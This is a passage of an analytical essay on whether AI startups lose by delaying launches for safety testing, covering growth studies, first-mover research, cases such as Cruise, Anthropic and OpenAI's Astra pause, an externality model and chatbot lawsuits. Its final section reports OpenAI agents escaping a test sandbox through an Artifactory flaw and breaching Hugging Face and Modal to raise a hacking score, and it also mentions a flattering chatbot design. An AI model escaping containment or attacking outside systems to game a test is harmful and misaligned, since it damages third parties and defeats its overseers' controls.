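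This only partly supports the argument for momentum. Under the formula, the market's best growth comes once and then fades, so a company that misses it can't get it back. But if demand comes in waves, a startup that spent the 18-month lull on testing would have lost little, and it could have sold a sounder product in the next wave. The founder would have to know which part of the cycle the market was in, which is much easier to see afterwards.

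### Whether one good year leads to another

Economists have studied for decades whether companies' growth persists, using samples that include failed companies and companies that investors would avoid. The starting point is Gibrat's law, which the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. According to *Scaling behavior in economics*, Gibrat assumed that a company's growth rate doesn't depend on its size and that its growth in one period is unrelated to its growth in the next. The logarithm of its size then follows a random walk, like the position of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether each step goes forward or back.

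If Gibrat were right, momentum would not exist. A company that lost four weeks of growth would stay smaller than it might have been, because nothing would push it to catch up, but its growth prospects would be as good as before. In early tests, Singh and Whittington found that companies that grew quickly in one year tended to do so in the next, while Hall found no such pattern.

Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2017), in *Bursting into life*, suspected that a company's age affects whether its growth carries over from one year to the next. They used the 1998 to 2008 accounts of all limited companies in Sweden that had sales and at least one employee and had not been through a merger. This gave them 157,439 companies for 2008. They then estimated how much a company's sales growth in one year depended on its growth the year before, allowing for its size and industry conditions.

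Among companies less than five years old, the coefficient was 0.041. If one young company grew 10 percentage points faster than another last year, it would typically grow about 0.4 of a point faster this year. For companies aged five to nine, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For those aged 10 to 39, it was slightly negative, so faster growth in one year tended to be followed by slightly slower growth in the next.

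Young companies do have momentum, which Coad and colleagues describe as success breeding success, but it is tiny. Past growth, size and industry together explained less than half a percent of the variation in the young companies' growth. If growth carried over as the 70 percent rule suggests, a 10-point lead would become 7 points the next year instead of 0.4. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since most Swedish companies are small businesses that never set out to grow fast. Another part comes from averaging, because luck cancels out across a portfolio but not within one company. For example, a single large contract can double a small company's sales one year and not be repeated the next.

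The researchers also checked whether failing companies had produced the pattern, since a company that shrinks two years in a row before it closes also counts as persistent. They repeated the analysis with only companies that survived until 2009, and the early persistence remained. When they left out one-person businesses, it became stronger and lasted until about age eight. They suggest that young companies may do well to seek growth first, because early growth leads to more growth. This supports the founders' view, but the data come from yearly accounts, which can't show the effect of a pause of a few weeks.

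Extremely fast growth seems the least likely to last. Earlier studies that Coad and colleagues review found the sharpest reversals among the fastest-growing tenth of companies. George Foster, an accounting professor at Stanford, and his co-authors found a similar pattern in seven published rankings of fast-growing companies. Only 30 percent of the companies appeared for a second year running and fewer than 10 percent for a third, according to *Your Company Is on a High-Growth List!* (Waikar, 2024). Some had probably stopped submitting their figures once growth slowed. But most rankings compare revenue with three or four years earlier, which smooths out the swings. Foster estimates that fewer than 5 percent would reappear if the rankings used one-year growth.

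Companies that never paused must make up much of that turnover. If a startup's growth drops after a careful launch, it might have dropped anyway, though the founders could easily blame the launch.

### Recovering after a stall

The strongest evidence that companies usually don't regain lost momentum is in McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow*, a study of about 3,000 software and online companies between 1980 and 2012. *Grow fast or die slow* calls companies "supergrowers" if they were still growing more than 60 percent a year when they reached $100 million in sales. About 85 percent of supergrowers failed to keep up that pace, and fewer than a quarter of those got it back. The ones that did were still worth 53 percent less than companies that had never slowed. McKinsey wrote that easing off "for even a short stint had dramatic long-term consequences", and quoted bankers who call this the Humpty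 Dumpty problem.

That wording suggests companies chose to ease off, but McKinsey's own warning signs of a stall are things like a saturated market, new competitors and the loss of key staff. A company that has sold to nearly everyone who wants its product will slow down and stay slow, whether or not it chose to ease off.

The recovery rate also looks better when compared with how rare such fast growth is. Only 10 percent of companies with $100 million to $200 million in sales were growing at the supergrowers' pace. If anywhere near a quarter of former supergrowers recovered, they were more likely to reach that pace again than an average company was to reach it at all. The same article separately reports that, of 217 fast-growing companies that slipped a growth category within three years of reaching $100 million, about a third climbed back to the fastest rates.

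McKinsey also reported that a software company growing 20 percent a year has a 92 percent chance of ceasing to exist within a few years. The investor Tunguz attributes this to the funding and hiring problems that founders also warn about, but slow growth can also be a symptom of a product few people want. Many slow-growing companies also still exist. In SaaS Capital's *2026 Private B2B SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 private companies that sell software to businesses, the median growth rate was 22 percent, so about half of the respondents were growing more slowly than that. Companies that had already closed could not respond.

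Large companies recover at similar rates. Bain's *Founder's Mentality* reports that only one in seven regain their past momentum after a serious stall. Later McKinsey research, described in European Business Magazine, found that 16 percent of companies in the slowest-growing quarter from 2014 to 2019 moved into the fastest quarter over the next five years. If past growth made no difference, 25 percent would have done so, which suggests that slow growth was a handicap, though some companies overcame it.

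The smallest startups seem to face the worst odds. Standard Metrics found that about 15 percent of companies with less than $1 million in revenue pass $1 million each year, typically after growing by more than 200 percent. The others' revenue stays flat, and the analysts say a company that hasn't passed $1 million within a year or two almost certainly won't. Altman's warning fits these companies best, though many of them probably never had momentum.

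Growth rates change more often among larger startups. D'Onofrio and Ding say it is very rare for a mediocre grower to become a fast one, but they describe one exception, Procore, which makes construction software. When its annual recurring revenue was below $10 million, Procore was in the slowest-growing quarter of their portfolio. Between $25 million and $50 million, it was in the fastest quarter, and it went public in 2021 valued at more than $10 billion.

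Standard Metrics found that the quarter of companies in its sample that spent the largest share of revenue on research and development in 2024 grew 39 percent that year and 60 percent the next. Its analysts acknowledge that companies that spent heavily and failed may have dropped out of the sample, and rising demand for AI may have helped the rest. Most of the money presumably went to new features, and little if any to safety testing. But these companies put money into work that took a year to pay off, and their growth sped up afterwards. A startup that holds back a finished product for six weeks while customers wait is probably more like them than like a company that has run out of people to sell to.

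## Have companies that slowed down lost to those that did not?

Nobody seems to have followed a large group of AI companies to see whether those that delayed a product for safety did worse than the rest. Companies rarely announce such delays, and the founders of a startup that failed because of one have little reason to write about it. The closest systematic evidence is about how early companies enter a market and how early they expand. Nearly all of the few well-known cases involve companies with a lot of money.

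### Companies that were first to market

In the 1980s most marketing researchers believed that the first company in a market usually kept a large share of it. They relied mainly on a business database called PIMS, in which pioneers held about 29 percent of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that PIMS covered only businesses that had survived and let them classify themselves as pioneers, which 52 percent did.

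Golder and Tellis used articles and books, many written when each market was new, to identify the pioneer, the company that had actually sold the product first. They studied 50 kinds of product and had full data for 36, from breakfast cereal to personal computers. They counted a pioneer as failed if its brand had stopped selling that kind of product. They also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market started to grow quickly.

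| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47 percent | 8 percent |
| Average market share | 10 percent | 28 percent |
| Still led the market when studied | 11 percent | 53 percent |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM, which led the market when Golder and Tellis studied it, entered in 1981. In the postwar markets, a pioneer typically led for only five years.

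Golder and Tellis's study is good evidence that a company can enter a market late and still win, but weaker evidence that waiting helps, because they chose the early leaders for having already succeeded. A fair test would compare pioneers with everyone who entered later, including the many who failed, and they didn't calculate how often later entrants failed. The closest figure they cite is an estimate that about a third of all new products fail. They also measured market share, not profit, so some of the failed pioneers may have made good money while they had the market to themselves.

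The delays in the study are also much longer than a security review, and no company in it delayed for safety reasons. Golder and Tellis think the early leaders won because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it. More than half of them still led when the study was done, often decades later. Being ahead when a market takes off seems to matter a lot, even if being first doesn't. That fits the earlier calculation that a pause does the most harm while a market is opening up.

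Being early helps less when technology improves quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study that also used data on 36 kinds of product, examined "vintage effects", the advantage later companies get from building with newer technology. Where these effects were strong, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality, and better where buyers cared more about variety. Vintage effects are very strong in AI, because a startup founded this month can rent a better model than any that existed last year. But an older startup can usually rent the same model, whereas an older manufacturer might have to replace a factory to use newer technology.

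### Startups that expanded early

Ronnie Lee, a management professor at Wharton, once ran a startup whose investors urged it to grow quickly. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton, "I followed their advice, and it led to the company's ultimate demise." The company had spent its cash on expansion without working out its strategy.

Lee later studied the question with a Wharton colleague, J. Daniel Kim. Their paper, *When do startups scale* (2024), describes a choice between two risks. A startup that expands late gives rivals time to copy its idea (imitation risk), while one that expands early may commit its money and staff to an idea that turns out to be wrong (commitment risk).

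Lee and Kim studied 6.3 million job postings from about 38,000 American startups. They took a startup's first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson as the usual sign that it had begun to scale, according to the Strategic Management Society, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared. Startups that began scaling within their first six to 12 months were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail than the others. If 30 in every 100 of the later scalers failed, for instance, 36 to 42 in every 100 of the early ones would. Lee and Kim also found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to be bought or to list on the stock market.

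For a typical startup, then, committing too soon looks like a bigger danger than being copied. The link may not be causal, since overconfident founders might both hire early and make other mistakes. The study is also about hiring, not launching. A startup that released a rough product in its second month but hired its first salesperson in its eighteenth would count as a late scaler, and Altman would probably approve of it.

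These results therefore give only limited support for delaying a launch. A startup that holds its product back for testing also delays learning whether anyone wants it, and that learning is what reduces commitment risk. Letting in a small group of users during the tests would avoid much of that problem. The results apply more directly to a startup that has launched and is deciding whether to hire a sales team before it has fixed its security. The more successful startups in the sample tended to wait to hire in that situation.

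### Y Combinator companies since ChatGPT

If speed now decides which startups win, the fastest-growing startups should also be becoming the most valuable. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said its whole winter 2025 batch grew 10 percent a week, which he said had never happened before in early-stage investing. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers Behind the “Strongest Batch”* puts average revenue growth in the winter 2026 batch at 14 percent a week. Over 12 weeks, growing 10 percent a week roughly triples a company's size, and growing 14 percent a week makes it nearly five times as large.

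*Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* (Xodarap, 2025) uses the valuations of Y Combinator companies one and two years after the programme. Xodarap, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who was thinking of founding a company, had an AI model search the web for these valuations for every company, then checked a random sample and the top of each list by hand.

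Companies from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, made up 16 percent of those with a two-year valuation. A proportional share of the 20 most valuable would have been about three, but only one made the list, the healthcare startup Tennr. They made up 34 percent of companies with a one-year valuation, or about seven of the top 20, but again only one made the list, the legal AI startup Legora. After two years, the newer companies were worth $13.3 million on average, compared with $46.1 million for the older ones.

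Xodarap warns that most private valuations are never published, that higher interest rates may have lowered recent ones, and that many of the best AI startups, including Cursor, never went through Y Combinator. Data from the payments company Stripe conflict with the valuations, showing that AI companies' revenue grows faster than other companies' did. Xodarap suggests that profit margins could explain the difference, because investors pay less for each dollar of revenue if most of it is spent on computing.

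Another explanation, from a reader of the post, is that AI may help startups reach their first revenue sooner but also make them easier to copy, and so worth less two years later. In that case, Tan's figures and Xodarap's could both be right, and the pattern would resemble the post-programme slump that Altman described in 2015.

This evidence suggests that a few months of very fast growth are a poor guide to a company's value two years later, so a founder who gives up some of that growth for a security review may lose less than it seems. But the evidence doesn't compare careful startups with hasty ones, and the data stop in mid-2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

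### Cruise and Waymo

Critics of haste often cite Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding into several other cities at the time.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding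 the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion.

Haste was only part of Cruise's trouble. Regulators said that Cruise had at first failed to tell them about the dragging, and a more candid company might have got its permits back sooner. When General Motors withdrew, it also blamed the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. Google had begun the Waymo project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before Cruise had one anywhere. Waymo thus entered the market early but expanded more slowly than Cruise, a combination that Lee and Kim's results favour.

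Cruise never recovered from being forced to stop, so a believer in momentum could cite it as support. But that stop was open-ended and came with a public loss of trust. A company that plans a six-week pause can choose the timing, keep its existing service running and tell customers when the pause will end.

The case also applies better to some AI companies than to others. Robotaxi companies need a permit to operate, so one accident can suddenly close the business. A startup selling a scheduling tool needs no permit, and after a serious bug it will probably lose customers one at a time. Startups selling to hospitals or banks are somewhere in between, since a few large customers can act almost like a regulator.

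### Google's late start

Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed. It announced the underlying model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept the chatbot from the general public, partly because executives worried that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the best-known AI product in the world within weeks.

Google then hurried to announce a rival called Bard in February 2023. Its promotional material contained a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard later became Gemini, and on 28 October 2026 Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

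So a delay of months did not keep Google out of the market. Google probably did lose first place because of it, since ChatGPT already had 900 million weekly users early in 2026, and a weekly count is harder to reach than a monthly one. Google could also advertise Gemini to people who already used its search engine and Android phones. A startup that released an equally good chatbot a few months after ChatGPT would not have had that audience. Google also had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution, since a chatbot that answered questions directly could have hurt its search advertising.

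### Anthropic's held-back models

Anthropic is a more useful case because it was a young company when it first held a model back. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It later said that it used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between it and public models had narrowed.

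Anthropic had almost no revenue before that release. Its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $5 billion that August, so the delay wasn't fatal. It may still have been very expensive. If Anthropic had released a good chatbot in the summer of 2022, Claude might have become the household name that ChatGPT is now. Anthropic instead built its business mainly on companies and programmers, and nobody knows how much larger it would be if it had reached the general public first.

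The second case is easier to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, mostly ones that could use it to defend important software. Everyone else could use only weaker Claude models.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, scored about 156. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 162. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year, so ordinary customers who stayed with Claude were using a model roughly five months behind OpenAI's.

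On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and retook the lead with a score of about 162.5, less than a point above OpenAI's model. Fable 5 came out alongside a more powerful model, Mythos 5, and had guardrails that passed certain high-risk questions to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses*. Restricting access had therefore left Anthropic's public models behind for about two months.

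Anthropic's revenue grew throughout. In early April, the company said it was earning at a pace of more than $30 billion a year. It took in $16.8 billion from July to September, a pace of about $67 billion a year. That was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, when the restrictions began, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion for that earlier quarter. Customers were mostly paying for Claude Code and other products that Anthropic never withheld. The restricted release may also have worked as advertising, since businesses heard that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell freely.

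Safeguards can make a product worse as well as delay it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 came back with stricter filters after a temporary suspension tied to US export controls. The filters sometimes flagged programmers doing ordinary debugging, and the model scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than in June. A rival with looser filters could win over those programmers even if it launched later.

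### Companies that could afford to wait

Alphabet funded both Waymo and Gemini, and Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, around the time it trained a version of Claude that it then held back. These companies had enough money to survive a delay of several months. Their survival is weak evidence about a startup with six months of cash, because the same delay could force it to close.

Failed cautious startups are also hard to find. Suppose a startup built a chatbot in 2022, spent the winter testing it and ran out of money before the launch. It would have had no users and probably no press coverage, and its founders might well have blamed ChatGPT. Golder and Tellis could find failed pioneers in old magazines because those companies had sold something. Lee and Kim could count failed startups because job postings remain after a company closes, but nobody can tell from a posting whether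 a startup waited for safety reasons or because it had nothing ready to sell.

Some startups that failed because they rushed are also missing from the record. Cruise is famous because its car injured someone and a regulator intervened. A startup that released a buggy product and quietly lost its customers would leave as little trace as one that tested for too long, so it's hard to say whether counting the missing companies would make rushing or slowing down look better.

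### OpenAI's pause on Astra

The closest thing to a direct test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI publicly delayed a finished or nearly finished model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. In July, some of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI then slowed or stopped much of its research to secure the environments where it trained and tested models.

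It was still doing so when a second concern arose. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. "We need a little longer to do this safely," Altman wrote that day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

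Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had publicly held back a model over its hacking abilities before. OpenAI gave further details in two later posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

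| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's release | "A certain number of weeks" |
| Astra's most advanced cyber features | Limited to a small group at launch |

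The phrase about the release comes from a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said only that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and never gave a cost in dollars or an exact number of weeks.

OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring, in which automated systems watch a model's actions and reasoning, adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab would get about a sixth less of that work done. This may matter more than the two-week pause because it lasts as long as the monitoring does, and, as the growth arithmetic showed, a lasting slowdown sets a company back much more than a single late launch.

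OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations and over the following days to paying users. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model would help with tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would refuse more advanced ones, such as writing a sample attack to prove a flaw is real. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The limits probably cost OpenAI some sales, since Forlini reports that OpenAI regards selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

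Even so, Astra was strong when it launched. It scored 169 on Epoch's index, about six and a half points above Fable 5's score in June. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that lead equals more than five months of progress, while a four-week delay equals about one point. But the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, though Astra did the same tasks for about 40 percent of the cost.

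Astra held the top score on Epoch's index for a little over nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, on 9 November. If the delay was four weeks and OpenAI could otherwise have released an equally good model in early August, Astra would have led for more than 13 weeks without the delay, so it lost about 30 percent of its potential time at the top. That loss matters because customers switch between labs, and the figure is probably the best support the episode offers for the momentum argument.

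Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals' releases. Epoch AI's list of release dates supports this but suggests that OpenAI was already behind before the pause. Between mid-April and late July, Anthropic released five Claude models, while OpenAI's main releases were GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Even with the delay, Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, which had itself come out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5.

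The episode is still an imperfect test. OpenAI slowed down partly because the Hugging Face breach had exposed weaknesses that it urgently needed to fix. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. OpenAI's rivals were distracted too, and it might have lost more ground if they had not been. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic and Meta had also just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

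OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The dates don't fit well with the pause being the cause. Astra was on sale throughout those two months, and in the first month it had the highest score on Epoch's index. Spending by the heaviest corporate buyers of AI had also peaked in July, before OpenAI announced any delay to Astra.

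If the pause had driven customers away, the losses should have started in late July or August, when OpenAI's existing models had to compete without Astra. But according to the available figures, Codex was still growing about four times as fast as Claude Code in the four weeks to 10 August, which include the start of the slowdown.

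## Who pays when a product is shipped before it is safe?

A company that delays a launch bears most of the cost in lost sales and cash. If it launches too early and the product fails, much of the harm may fall on its users, their customers, or people who have never heard of the company. Economists call the harm a company's decision causes to people outside it an externality. A founder can therefore be right that a delay would hurt the company and still be wrong to launch, because the founder hasn't counted other people's losses.

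### How long a company would choose to test

Suppose a company can test its product for t weeks before launch, and each week costs it D in lost business. With no testing, the product would do expected harm H, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Each week of testing removes a fixed proportion of the remaining danger, so after t weeks the expected harm is H·e^(−at), where a measures how quickly the tests work. The company bears only a share of that harm, λ, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. It therefore wants to keep this total as low as possible:

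D·t + λ·H·e^(−at)

Another week of testing is worthwhile for the company as long as it reduces the company's share of the harm by more than D. The company therefore stops testing at t = (1/a)·ln(λaH/D). Society bears all of the harm, so its best stopping time uses λ = 1, which gives t = (1/a)·ln(aH/D). The company stops (1/a)·ln(1/λ) weeks before that.

If H is $100 million, D is $1 million and a is 0.5, each week of testing removes about 39 percent of the remaining danger. A company that bears a tenth of the harm tests for about 3.2 weeks, while 7.8 weeks would be best for society. Testing for the other 4.6 weeks would cost the company $4.6 million and save it only $1.8 million, so it has no financial reason to continue, even though doing so would save other people $16.2 million.

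| Company's share of the harm | Weeks of testing it chooses | Expected harm left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent or less | 0 | $100 million |
| 10 percent | 3.2 | $20 million |
| 50 percent | 6.4 | $4 million |
| 100 percent | 7.8 | $2 million |

Even if a week's delay costs an AI company far more than this, as a founder might argue, the company would still test for less time than is best for society. A higher D shortens the best testing time for both, but if D were $10 million, the best time for society would still be 3.2 weeks, while the company would do no testing. So showing that delay is expensive doesn't rebut the objection about externalities.

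D also overstates what waiting costs society, because some of the business the company loses goes to a rival, which gains the same amount. If that business accounts for half of D, waiting costs society only $500,000 a week, and the best testing time for society rises to 9.2 weeks, while the company still stops testing after 3.2 weeks.

This last point assumes that the rival's product is about as useful and as safe. If customers switch to an untested product, the delay may prevent little harm. Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security, made a similar objection when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, saying that models anyone can download already have similar abilities (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). People who would have benefited from the product also lose by waiting, and the company's lost revenue may not reflect their full loss.

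### Companies that can't pay

Lawsuits raise λ by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. A company is "judgment-proof" if it could lose a case and be unable to pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, shows that such a company tends to take too little care, because losses beyond its assets cost it nothing extra.

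Suppose a startup has $2 million, and an accident with its product would do $100 million of damage. The accident is certain without testing, but each week of testing makes it less likely. Even if the startup is sure to lose in court, it can pay only 2 percent of the damage. With the same a and D as before, it does no testing. It would still do none if the court awarded $1 billion in damages, because the startup would lose only its $2 million, and its shareholders only what they invested.

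A short runway makes this worse. A startup with three months of cash may have to close if its launch goes badly, so the threat of a lawsuit two years later hardly matters to it. Such a startup also has the most reason to fear a delay, so lawsuits often do least to deter the companies for which the momentum argument is most convincing.

Growth reduces the problem, since a company as rich as Lovable now has enough money to be worth suing. Victims can sometimes also sue a richer partner. In 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies, the startup behind the chatbot Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact. She also sued Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Frontier labs can pay damages for most accidents themselves, and would be unable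 to pay only after a catastrophe.

### Chatbot users

The best-known claim that haste harmed a user is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and he moved the launch of GPT-4o, planned for later that year, to 13 May. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

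The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports". It also quotes an employee who said colleagues planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and OpenAI's preparedness team, which called the process "squeezed". This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hurried. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, repeats the one-week claim, but that adds little unless the lawyers have found new evidence for it.

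It is much less clear whether the hurry contributed to Raine's death. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, so even a longer review might not have covered a teenager's conversations over many months. Raine's conversations began in September 2024, four months after the launch. By then OpenAI could have finished the tests it had cut short, and if it didn't, that failure may matter more than the launch date.

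Much of the complaint describes deliberate choices. It alleges that OpenAI made the model flattering, turned on its memory of past conversations by default, and ended chats over copyrighted song lyrics but not over self-harm. A company could test such features for a year and still keep them because they make people use the product more.

The complaint's most direct link between haste and the harm is a change to the model's guidelines. In July 2022, TIME reports, OpenAI's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before GPT-4o came out, the company changed them to require the chatbot to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. The family's lawyers call these rules contradictory and blame the rushed schedule. But a team with plenty of time might have made the same change, since refusing to talk to a distressed person also carries risks.

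OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the family's complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). PolitiFact reports that OpenAI also cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and said he had broken its terms of use. The Decoder adds that the company accused him of working around its safety filters. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said that the chats quoted in the original complaint needed more context, which it had given the court.

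The case is now part of a larger group. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. The family is suing over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, in April 2026. They allege that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If that is true, the problem remained almost two years after GPT-4o's launch, and it is hard to attribute that to one rushed week.

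A central question in the coordinated suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability doesn't apply. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will depend more on proving negligence, which would make the evidence about shortened testing more important.

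The attorneys general of eight states also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, but also that it rushed from one release to the next with too little testing. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. OpenAI therefore faces overlapping claims in nine states' courts, though none of these suits has yet established that haste caused a particular death.

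### People whose data is in an AI-built app

Lovable lets people publish an app without reading any of its code. Michael Truell, chief executive of Cursor, compares this to building a house without knowing what is under the floorboards. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*, he warns that "things start to kind of crumble" as people keep building on such code. Truell has an interest in saying this because he sells a competing tool to programmers, but researchers had already found serious faults in Lovable apps.

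In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed that an app made with Lovable exposed its users' data. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 apps that Lovable displayed on its site. In May, Semafor reported that 170 of them let anyone read information such as names, email addresses, financial details or secret keys for other services. The scan did not show how much of this data criminals had taken.

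In these apps, a visitor's browser requested data straight from the database. That is safe only if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see, and here the rules were missing or wrong. Someone who altered the request could read other people's records.

Palmer told Lovable about the problem in March, and the company added a security scanner in April. But he found that the scanner checked whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked. Lovable said afterwards that its security had improved but was not yet as good as it wanted.

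In February 2026, The Register reported that Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, had found an app hosted by Lovable that exposed more than 18,000 people's data. Lovable replied that it offers a free security scan before publication and that the app's owner had not acted on the recommendations.

It's plausible that haste caused these exposures, but the evidence is circumstantial, since nobody outside Lovable knows how long it tested or what it put off. A short test can find this kind of fault, though. A tester can log in as one user, request another user's record and see whether it comes back. In the formula, a is high when tests are quick. If a were 2 instead of 0.5, a company bearing a tenth of the harm would test for 1.5 weeks, while the best length for society would be 2.6 weeks, a gap of just over a week.

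But Lovable's share of the harm may be much smaller than a tenth. The people whose data leaks are the customers of Lovable's customers, and many of them don't know which tool built the app. European data protection law usually makes the person who runs the app responsible for the data, and that person may be a hobbyist with no money to pay damages. No court seems to have ruled on whether Lovable owes the victims anything.

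### Companies that had no part in the decision

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability.

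OpenAI's technical report says that the test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. The agents began communicating through Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, then used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of the sandbox and eventually into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

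According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that an agent had compromised an account there. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists compromised accounts on four services and reports that the agent broke into a sandbox on Modal's platform and launched the wider attack from there. The damage to Hugging Face is less certain. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, writes that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, which would be a great deal of work for a company that had no say in OpenAI's test.

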